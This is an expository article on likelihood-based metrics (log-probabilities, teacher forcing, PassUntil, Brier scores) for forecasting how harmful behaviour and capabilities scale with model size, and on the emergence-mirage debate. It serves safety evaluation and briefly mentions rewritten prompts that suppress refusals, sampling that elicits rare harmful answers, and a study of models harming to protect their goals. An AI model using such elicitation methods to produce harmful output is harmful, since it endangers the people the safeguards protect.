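# Likelihood-based metrics for tracking harmful model behavior across model size

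## What a likelihood measures that a refusal rate misses

Likelihood-based metrics record how much probability a language model gives to a piece of text or a kind of behavior. In AI safety, they supplement the refusal rate, a cruder and far more common metric that records the share of harmful requests a model declines. Developers and outside evaluators want to know whether a target behavior, such as giving harmful instructions or choosing a power-seeking option, becomes more frequent as models get larger. Ideally they would learn this from small models, before anyone has trained the large one. Counting harmful answers often can't show this, because if five models of increasing size all give zero, there is no trend from which to fit a scaling curve, which relates a measurement to model size or training compute.

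### Tokens, sampling and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer every time. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about once in twelve draws.

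The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Values below 1 make the most likely option even more likely. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59 and cuts "that" to 0.02, and at 0.1 the probability of "that" rounds to zero. A low temperature likewise makes rare harmful answers even rarer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model's answers to one fixed prompt and found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. A harmful-answer rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so a comparison across model sizes has to hold those settings fixed.

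A refusal rate means little for a base model, which has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Refusals mostly come from post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, post-training begins with instructions paired with good responses, then uses pairs of continuations in which people have marked one as preferred. Given a dangerous question, a base model may answer it or continue with a list of similar questions, since either is a plausible continuation of a web page. The probability of a given text, however, is defined the same way before and after post-training.

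### What zero harmful answers proves

Suppose an evaluator collects 300 answers and the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, flags none of them. If each answer has an independent chance p of showing the target behavior, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.01. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For n answers with none flagged, the bound is roughly 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts a 1983 warning from medicine, by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, that zero observed events do not justify a conclusion of zero risk.

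A test of 300 samples can barely distinguish between rates of harmful answers below 1%. A model that gives a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 has a 74% chance of giving none in 300 samples, and a model that gives one 1 time in 10 million has a 99.997% chance. The most likely result for both is zero, even though the first model gives harmful answers 10,000 times as often.

Ruling out rarer harms takes far more prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that keeping the chance of finding no harmful responses under 5% takes 299 trials at a true harm rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1%, and about 300,000 at 1 in 100,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model with a 1% harm rate would get through 520 independent prompts without a harmful response only 0.5% of the time, so a test of that size gives strong evidence about common failures but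 not rare ones. Even these trial counts are optimistic, because benchmark writers often produce families of similar prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, the standard correction that Kaur applies reduces 300 prompts to the equivalent of about 88.

Rates this low do occur in real models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five post-trained open models and drew 10,000 answers to each request. Under greedy decoding Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests; across 10,000 samples it gave at least one to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Even the ranking moved. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample counts and less safe past 1,000 samples per request. (One flagged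 answer in 10,000 is enough to count a request, so a judge that errs once in several thousand answers would inflate these totals.)

### Scoring a text the model did not write

A likelihood removes the wait for a rare event. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer y with T tokens, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

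$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To compute it, the evaluator gives the model the answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding text, even where the model would have written something else. This method is called teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as part of training, and it works equally well for measurement. One pass through the model gives this log-probability, whether the answer would appear once in ten samples or once in ten billion.

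Take an answer of 20 tokens, and suppose for simplicity that every token has the same probability.

| Probability per token | Log-probability of the answer | Probability of the answer | Expected appearances in 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13.9 | about 1 in a million | 0.0003 |
| 0.6 | −10.2 | about 4 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | −7.1 | about 8 in 10,000 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | −4.5 | about 1.2% | 3.5 |
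| 0.9 | −2.1 | about 12% | 36 |

The rows can be read as five models of increasing size. The per-token probability rises in equal steps, and the log-probability rises steadily with it. A tester with 300 samples would most likely record zero, zero, zero, then three or four harmful answers, then about 36. The whole-answer rate seems to jump, although the per-token probabilities did not. How far this explains the sudden gains in ability that researchers have reported in large models is a separate dispute. A tester who had the log-probabilities of the three smallest models could have predicted the rise, provided the trend held.

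In practice, a refusal count can stay flat while the log-probability of a refusal changes. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines 658 rewritten prompts on which a refusal detector found no refusals. It uses teacher forcing to measure the log-probability of one fixed seven-token refusal, "I can't fulfill that request." This averaged −24.5 on the original prompts and −8.4 on the rewritten ones, and it rose in 99.7% of the pairs. A log-probability of −8.4 is still a probability of only about 2 in 10,000, so a few hundred samples per prompt would seldom have included that sentence.

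### From one sentence to a behavior

At 200 tokens, even a probability of 0.9 per token leaves the exact answer below one in a billion. Nobody worries about one exact wording, though. A target behavior covers an enormous number of possible answers, and Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write its probability as a sum over every answer, up to a fixed length, that the judge J would count:

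$$P(\text{behavior} \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, J(x,y)=1} P(y \mid x)$$

The probability of the harmful behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers the judge would count as harmful, so the probability of any one of them is a lower bound on the total. The evaluator's chosen sentence gives such a bound only if the judge would count it, and the behavior may be much more probable than the bound. If the evaluator doesn't also score the token that ends the answer, the product of the token probabilities is the probability that an answer begins with the sentence. The bound then holds only if the judge would count the answer as harmful whatever follows the sentence. Nazeri and colleagues include that condition in their definition of a harmful answer.

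Likelihood-based metrics can also add up the probabilities of many harmful answers instead of scoring just one, by searching the tree of possible continuations. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B, on a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, plain sampling at temperature 1.0 found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of about 5% on the probability of a harmful answer. The search gave a lower bound of roughly 4 in 10 million. These bounds are five orders of magnitude apart, so the result shows that the probability is above zero but doesn't give a close estimate of it.

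Kapoor and colleagues keep only the most probable branches, which also undercounts. Their scores still ranged widely across four post-trained models that gave no harmful answers to 100 requests under greedy decoding: 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for Qwen2.5 at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Their trees run to eight tokens with at most two branches at each step, so the judge rates only the opening of an answer, not whether the rest would help anyone do harm.

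Many evaluators use a short phrase as a proxy for refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't". The phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals in a labeled set of 11,000 answers, but it separates refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.764 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is usable for averages but weak for single prompts. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, which is closer to the full definition. The sum favors short phrases, because each extra token multiplies a phrase's probability by another factor below one, and it counts some answers twice if one phrase on the list is the beginning of another. Dividing each phrase's log-probability by its length removes the bias toward short phrases, but the result no longer corresponds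 to the probability of any phrase.

The likelihoods of fixed sentences can also mislead about how often a model refuses. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that the small model Ouro-1.4B assigned a complying sentence a higher probability than a refusing one for 89.5% of harmful prompts. Yet when the model wrote its own answers, its refusal rate was 0.712 higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The paper uses the sentence comparison only to compare settings of the model, which seems the right use for such scores in general.

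### Log-probabilities, resampling and partial credit

Evaluators have three main ways to measure harmful behavior that is too rare to appear in sampled responses. Log-probabilities require the least computation, with one pass per text and no judge. The evaluator needs token-level probabilities for text they supply, which are available to anyone running an open-weight model but often not to customers of closed services. Choosing the text is the hard part. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) notes that raw log-probabilities change smoothly with scale, but that scores for a particular answer are noisy because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. One way to avoid this is to restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", if the behavior can be tested with a yes-or-no question.

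Massive resampling measures the behavior itself and needs only the model's written answers and a judge, so it works through an ordinary interface. For a single prompt, it estimates the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the target behavior, which some forecasts use as input. Rarer behaviors require more samples. If the behavior occurs at rate p, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes about 3/p samples, or 30 million at a rate of 1 in 10 million. Angell and colleagues judged about 3.1 million answers per model in their brute-force runs and still could not resolve rates far below 1 in 10,000 for a given request. Common failures require far fewer samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 samples per prompt and temperature and found failures at about 5.5% even at temperature 0. Importance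 sampling, which draws from a distribution where harmful answers are common and then reweights the results, cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 in tests by Angell and colleagues. However, it requires token probabilities, and their version also requires access to the model's internal activations.

Partial credit is a score that rises with progress toward a behavior or task. It suits tasks in which a model acts over many steps and there is no single text to score. If a task has five steps and a model succeeds at each one time in ten, it completes the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts, but a few hundred trials started at each step would measure all five rates. The evaluator needs a working copy of the task environment and a record of what the model did there, but not the probabilities the model assigns to text. Most of the work is in designing the steps, and the scores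 depend on an assumption about how the steps combine. Multiplying the five rates can give the wrong overall rate if success at one step depends on how the model got through the previous one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a related argument about long agent campaigns, where failure-free tests bound the risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do.

### Unwilling, ignorant or incoherent

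A model may assign a harmful answer a low probability because it lacks the capability to produce it or because it has a low propensity to do so. Capability is whether a model can do something, and propensity is how likely it is to do something it can do. For example, a small model may give a harmful answer a log-probability of −40 because post-training taught it to refuse, because it never learned the relevant facts, or because it cannot write a coherent paragraph.

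For forecasting, it matters whether a model rarely attempts harmful answers or rarely succeeds at them. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model attempts one times the probability that an attempt succeeds. A model that attempts 1 time in 1,000 and succeeds in half of its attempts has the same rate, 1 in 2,000, as a model that attempts half the time and succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. The second model's rate should climb as larger versions learn more, while the first model's depends on whether refusal training keeps pace. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) makes a similar distinction between harmful actions that are rare because the model favors refusal and those that are rare because most of its answers express neither choice. Forcing a choice between two labels makes scoring easy but hides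 incoherence, because it rules out the "neither" answers.

Refusal counts don't clearly separate answers that decline a request from answers that are incoherent. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), 91,090 answers to harmful requests carried both a phrase-based refusal label and a rating from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Of these, 8,917 matched no refusal phrase but were rated safe. Some may be polite evasions and others nonsense. To screen out garbled text, the paper also requires a coherent refusal to have a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is per token) below 50 under the original model.

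Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to explain why a harmful answer is improbable. If the answer is probable under the base model but improbable after post-training, refusal training is the likely cause. If it is improbable under both, missing knowledge or poor fluency is more likely, and the score of a harmless answer of similar difficulty can help to tell those two apart. Kaur observes that reproducing a harmful answer by sampling is strong evidence that a model can produce it, but when the behavior is rare, finding no harmful answers in a sample barely changes the odds that the model is capable of it.

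## The dispute over whether smooth scores remove sudden jumps

The dispute over sudden jumps first concerned model capabilities and later extended to harmful behavior. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a scaling curve, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

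On one set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. Scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at larger sizes, as happened on a test of word meaning in context. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause, but PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later beat chance. Wei and colleagues warned that risks might also appear suddenly as models grow, including inadvertent deception and harmful content.

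### The first attempts to smooth the jumps

Wei and colleagues recognized that the scoring method might create the apparent jumps. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so steady improvement in the parts of a long answer can look like a jump. In an appendix, they tried other scores on tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT give partial credit for text that resembles a reference answer. On three tasks in which the model writes its answer, the jump remained under all three scores.

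Cross-entropy is the negative average log-probability of the correct text, so lower is better. On six tasks, LaMDA models of up to 27 billion parameters were close to chance by the usual scores, yet their cross-entropy improved steadily with size, an improvement that exact match and accuracy did not detect. On the three written-answer tasks, however, the cross-entropy curve had an elbow at the size where the usual scores began to rise sharply, and Wei and colleagues found nothing in the earlier part of the curve that would have let them predict where the jump would occur.

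Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice results also show that likelihood can rise without a gain in ability. The average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as models grew, and separated only around the size at which accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues attribute the shared movement to larger models making less extreme guesses. For example, on a two-option test, a model that ignores the question and puts 99% on one option at random has an average log-probability of −2.31 for both the right and wrong answers. A model that splits its probability evenly gets −0.69 for both. Its log-probability for the right answer is much higher, but neither model is better than chance at identifying that answer.

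### Exact match against token edit distance

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score had produced many of the reported jumps. Their argument starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. If the loss is (N/c)^α, with α negative, the probability of getting one token right is

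$$p = \exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

which rises smoothly toward 1. Now let the answer have L tokens and suppose that errors are independent. Exact match requires every token to be right. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Approximately,

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p).$$

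For a five-digit answer, with each digit counted as a token, the two scores behave very differently.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average edit distance | Exact match | Expected correct answers in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7.8% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% | 33 |

Edit distance falls by one at each step, while exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply, as the whole-answer rate did for the 20-token answer earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this mainly to raising p to the fifth power, which would bend the curve even with unlimited questions. The lesser effect they identify is that a small test can't measure very low accuracy. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so the model in the top row will almost certainly score zero, and the model in the second row will do so 36% of the time.

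Adding questions improves only the test's resolution. With about 9,400 questions, the top model would have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. The exact-match curve would still bend, but it can be extrapolated if its values are known. If each of an answer's L tokens has probability p of being correct, the exact-match rate is p^L, and its logarithm is L log p. Exact match measured finely enough therefore gives the same information as the log-probability. An evaluator who cares about complete successes can keep counting them, but needs a very large test.

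Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the answer had four or five digits, exact match jumped as models grew, while edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved smoothly. When they generated more test problems, every model's exact match was above chance and fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies. This is good evidence for these two tasks, but four model sizes are few points for judging whether a curve is smooth, and they acknowledge that the formula's assumption of independent errors is false.

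They also re-examined BIG-Bench and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two of its 39 preferred metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the right option is the most probable and none otherwise. In response to the partial-credit results of Wei and colleagues, they argued that a score can give partial credit and still change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly. BLEU is zero if no run of four tokens matches the reference, and in simulations BLEU and a version of ROUGE both fell sharply as the error rate per token rose slightly.

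In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer attributed the mirage to the choice of metric alone. The paper itself claims only that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out real ones.

### The Brier score and a threshold in pretraining loss

For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the Brier score, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² for the right option plus 0.25² for each of the three wrong ones, a total of 0.75.

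Three hypothetical models each give the same probabilities for every question on a test where A, B, C and D are right equally often.

| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Score when A is right | Score when A is wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The average score halves from the first row to the last. Yet all three models are right 25% of the time (if the last one breaks ties at random), and all three give the right answer an average probability of 0.25. The later models are less overconfident but no better at identifying the right answer. A model whose predictions don't depend on the question can't average below 0.75 on such a test, so scores can improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 even if every model is purely guessing.

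In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged the argument that sudden jumps are a mirage created by the choice of metric. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy on the training text, instead of by size. In their main experiment, they tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 datasets throughout training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and math word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

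They then rescored two of those four, the English exam set MMLU and the Chinese set C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold, so it gave no early signal of the ability. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, which is the score for giving all four options equal probability. That improvement therefore didn't reflect the ability.

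Du and colleagues also reinterpreted the LaMDA results. The four tasks have two, two, four and five options, and if Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, uniform guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. By those baselines, only the largest model beats guessing, so the sudden jump would reappear. The division is a guess, based on one plotted score that would otherwise be implausibly low for the smallest model.

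A Brier score below 0.75 shows that a model does better than uniform guessing, but a score above 0.75 doesn't prove ignorance. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right half the time averages 1.0, even though its accuracy is twice the chance level. Du and colleagues' conclusion about MMLU and C-Eval is well supported because accuracy and correct-choice probability were also at chance. Their reinterpretation of the LaMDA results is weaker because it rests on the Brier score.

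The loss threshold of 2.2 is also hard to use in advance. Loss values depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so other developers can't adopt the same number. Scaling laws can predict when a planned model will reach a given loss, but developers can locate the threshold only after a model has crossed it on comparable data.

### Different results from the same recipe

Every study so far compares models as if each size had one result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, runs that had learned to handle longer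 sums and runs that had not. Results for a single seed could change smoothly across sizes or jump suddenly, depending on the seed.

To check whether exact match had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues used teacher forcing to compute the loss on each token of the correct answer, took the highest loss for each problem, and averaged these over the problems. The two clusters remained. This score is continuous, but one badly predicted digit still determines the result for the whole sum, so this finding alone would be only weak evidence that the metric didn't create the clusters.

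A second experiment avoids that weakness. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training it in 80 runs on text of which 10% was MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0% accuracy because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format; the others reached 25% or more. The distribution of loss on the answers across runs also had two peaks (p < 0.001 in a test for a single peak), while that of the general training loss had one. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every run scored around chance or above. How often such a split occurs in full-scale training remains open, because resetting a few layers is only a less compute-intensive substitute for training from scratch, and the clusters mostly separate runs that learned the format from runs that didn't.

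In the addition experiment, the share of runs that succeed changes gradually, but the most common result jumps once successes outnumber failures. A study with one run per size can't measure that share. If one run in five acquires a behavior at some size, the study will miss it four times out of five, and a likelihood measured on a run without the behavior won't necessarily reveal it. A forecast would need both the probability that a run acquires the behavior and the strength of the behavior in the runs that do.

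### Easy questions, hard questions and the limits of edit distance

Averaging over questions can also hide changes that a finer score would reveal. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models with a modified Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. With this score, the curve for a dataset of Persian questions became smooth, but the curves for MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic dataset still jumped.

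Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. On the hardest questions, performance first got worse with size and later improved. On the easiest, it rose, dipped and rose again. The early changes in the two groups roughly canceled out, which kept the average flat. One hard MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow". Small models had learned enough to recognize the topic but missed the negation. They gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't".

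Wu and Lo used only the models below the jump to fit separate curves for easy and hard questions, then averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted the climb on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped fit missed. But it is more a reconstruction than a forecast, because they located the jump by eye on the full accuracy curve before excluding the models above it, and they chose the shapes of the fitted curves to suit the patterns they had seen.

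Wu and Lo's method covers only multiple-choice tests. For tasks scored by exact match, they require a continuous score that separates easy questions from hard ones and correlates with exact match. Token edit distance guarantees neither. Suppose one model gets one digit wrong in each of 100 four-digit sums, while another gets 75 sums entirely right and every digit wrong in the other 25. Both have an average edit distance of 1, but their exact-match scores are 0% and 75%. The formula p^L would predict 32% for both because it assumes errors are independent. Edit distance is also a poor guide to how close a model came to solving a problem. If the correct sum is 5,000, the answer 4,999 has four wrong digits and 9,000 has one.

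### From arithmetic to harmful answers

LaMDA and GPT-3 models were improving at sizes where the usual scores stayed near zero or chance, so the log-probability of a harmful answer could rise before one appears in a test. It could also rise only because a larger model writes more fluently or spreads its probability more evenly, so it is useful to compare it with the score of a harmless answer. Many harms are closer to exact match than to edit distance. Malicious code with one wrong line may not run, so a score that improves as the number of wrong lines falls could improve smoothly for years while no version works.

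A smooth curve also doesn't show the model size at which a behavior becomes common. To find that, evaluators need to know how the score relates to the behavior's frequency, and they can fit that relation only on models where they can measure both. Wu and Lo could convert their score into accuracy because even a model that guesses gets some multiple-choice questions right. If a small model has never been seen to give a harmful answer, evaluators have no usable frequency to fit, so they have to either sample until harmful answers appear or assume the relation.

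## Sampling until the first successes: PassUntil

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) based a forecasting method on PassUntil, which samples answers until successes appear. For each question, the evaluator samples and checks one answer at a time, stopping at the r-th success. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K.

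Hu and colleagues tested capabilities rather than harms. Their main tasks were HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and two BIG-Bench tasks, working out dates and naming a film from a row of emojis. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped sampling a question after 10,000 attempts for code and 100,000 for the other tasks. They sampled instead of scoring a reference solution because most problems have many correct solutions, and even a single string can be tokenized in several ways (GPT-4's tokenizer can encode "123" in at least three).

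### Bias and cost

The estimate r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate p, but it is too high on average because every run ends on a success. When p = 0.001 and r = 1, the average wait is 1,000 attempts, but about one run in ten succeeds within 105 attempts and gives an estimate more than nine times too high. These early successes raise the average of 1/K to 0.0069, about seven times the true rate. With r = 2, the average estimate is about twice the true rate.

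Leaving out the final attempt, which is a success by construction, removes the bias. The estimate becomes (r − 1)/(K − 1), and for r of at least 2,

$$E\!\left[\frac{r-1}{K-1}\right] = \sum_{k \ge r} \frac{r-1}{k-1}\binom{k-1}{r-1}p^{r}(1-p)^{k-r} = p\sum_{k \ge r}\binom{k-2}{r-2}p^{r-1}(1-p)^{k-r} = p.$$

The last sum equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible number of attempts needed to reach r − 1 successes. The formula is useless for r = 1, where it gives zero however many attempts are needed. If sampling reaches a cap of n attempts with only s successes, fewer than r, using s/n as the estimate for that question keeps the whole procedure unbiased.

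The bias matters for scaling curves because, with r = 1, it grows as successes get rarer. The average estimate is 2.6 times too high at a pass rate of 10% and 11.5 times too high at 1 in 100,000. Small models' pass rates therefore look higher than they are, and the curve comes out too flat. With r = 2, the factor stays close to 2 for all rare successes, so the bias shifts the curve but barely changes its slope. Comparing a forecast with a pass rate measured by the same estimator wouldn't reveal the flattening or the shift.

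The expected number of attempts is r/p, so a behavior ten times as rare takes ten times as many attempts to measure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, two successes take 200,000 attempts on average, twice the highest cap that Hu and colleagues used. Two successes also give only a rough estimate, because the relative error is about 1/√r. Reducing the error to 10% takes around 100 successes, or 10 million attempts per question at that rate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) describe the computation needed for such sampling as significant and sometimes intractable.

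### The task scaling law

Hu and colleagues derive a curve for the pass rate from the scaling law for loss. They assume that one correct answer is much more probable than the others, that the loss on each of its tokens falls toward zero as the number of parameters N grows, and that all its tokens improve at the same speed α. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives

$$\text{pass rate} = \exp\!\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right), \qquad \log(-\log \text{pass rate}) = \log c - \alpha \log N.$$

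This is the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used for a single token, applied to a whole answer. It predicts that log(−log pass rate) is linear in log N. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters passes 1 time in 100,000 and one with a billion passes 1 time in 1,000. The negative logarithm of the pass rate falls from 11.5 to 6.9, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.6. Multiplying by 0.6 again gives a pass rate of 1.6% at 10 billion parameters. If we assumed instead that the pass rate itself rises a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in size, the forecast would be 10%. Both formulas fit the two measurements exactly, so the choice of formula alone changes the forecast by a factor of six.

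To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text. Each series had seven sizes, from about 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the six smaller models and used them to forecast the largest model's performance. The dataset-level fit draws one line through the pass rates averaged over all questions. The instance-level fit gives each question its own curve and averages the forecasts, because questions improve at very different speeds. On one easy HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard problem, the three smallest models never passed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8%.

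Many hard questions had too few successes to fit a curve to each one. For these, Hu and colleagues used the test loss on the reference answer, which is a teacher-forced log-probability with the sign reversed. They fitted the relation between loss and pass rate on easier questions, where they had both. Then they extrapolated each hard question's loss to the largest model and converted it into a pass rate. An evaluator could do the same for harm by fitting the relation on requests that a small model sometimes answers and applying it to requests that it has never answered. The weak point is the assumption that the relation found on easy questions also holds for hard ones. Hu and colleagues stress that the loss on a single question doesn't determine its pass rate.

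The table compares the forecasts with the measured pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter models. Errors are relative to the measured rate.

| Task | Training data | Measured pass rate | Error of dataset-level fit | Error of instance-level fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | code and text | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | code and text | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
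| Emoji Movie | code and text | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the best of eight results and is probably partly luck, since retraining the same model with another random seed could easily change its pass rate by more than that. The other errors are still small for pass rates this low. On Date Understanding, one attempt at each of the 47 questions would have given the largest model a score of zero about 85% of the time. But fitting each question separately made the Emoji Movie forecast worse, and the forecasts only extended from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, which takes about 2.5 times as much training compute. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that the findings may not carry over to larger models, where sudden gains are most common.

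There is some evidence that the shape of the curve carries over. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the same form to models of up to 17 billion parameters, using training compute in place of parameters. They then forecast scores for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The average relative error was 4.7% over twelve benchmarks, with 5.1% on HumanEval and 13.4% on LBPP, another coding test. But they fitted only runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their result therefore supports the formula where ordinary tests already work, but provides little evidence about pass rates near 1 in 100,000.

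### Tasks that outgrow the law

Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting dates with exclamation marks between the parts. On three of them, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 samples per question. Reaching the "infinite resolution" in the paper's title would require infinite computation. On the other five tasks, the pass rate grew faster at larger sizes than the law predicts, so a straight line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the pass rates of the larger ones.

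They call this accelerated emergence and suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one taking over as models grow. A curve that assumes two such mechanisms fitted the data well, but they chose it after seeing the results and didn't use it to make a forecast. The curve for a task with several steps should bend the other way, because if each step follows the law at its own speed, the slowest step eventually limits performance on the whole task. An evaluator with four or five low pass rates for a harmful behavior would have trouble telling which way the curve will bend, and missing an acceleration is the more dangerous mistake.

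### Predicting many attempts from few samples

A related problem is predicting how often one model will succeed if users can try many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over questions. For a question with pass rate p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Estimating pass@k directly takes at least k samples per question, so evaluators often extrapolate from fewer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two common ways of extrapolating fail.

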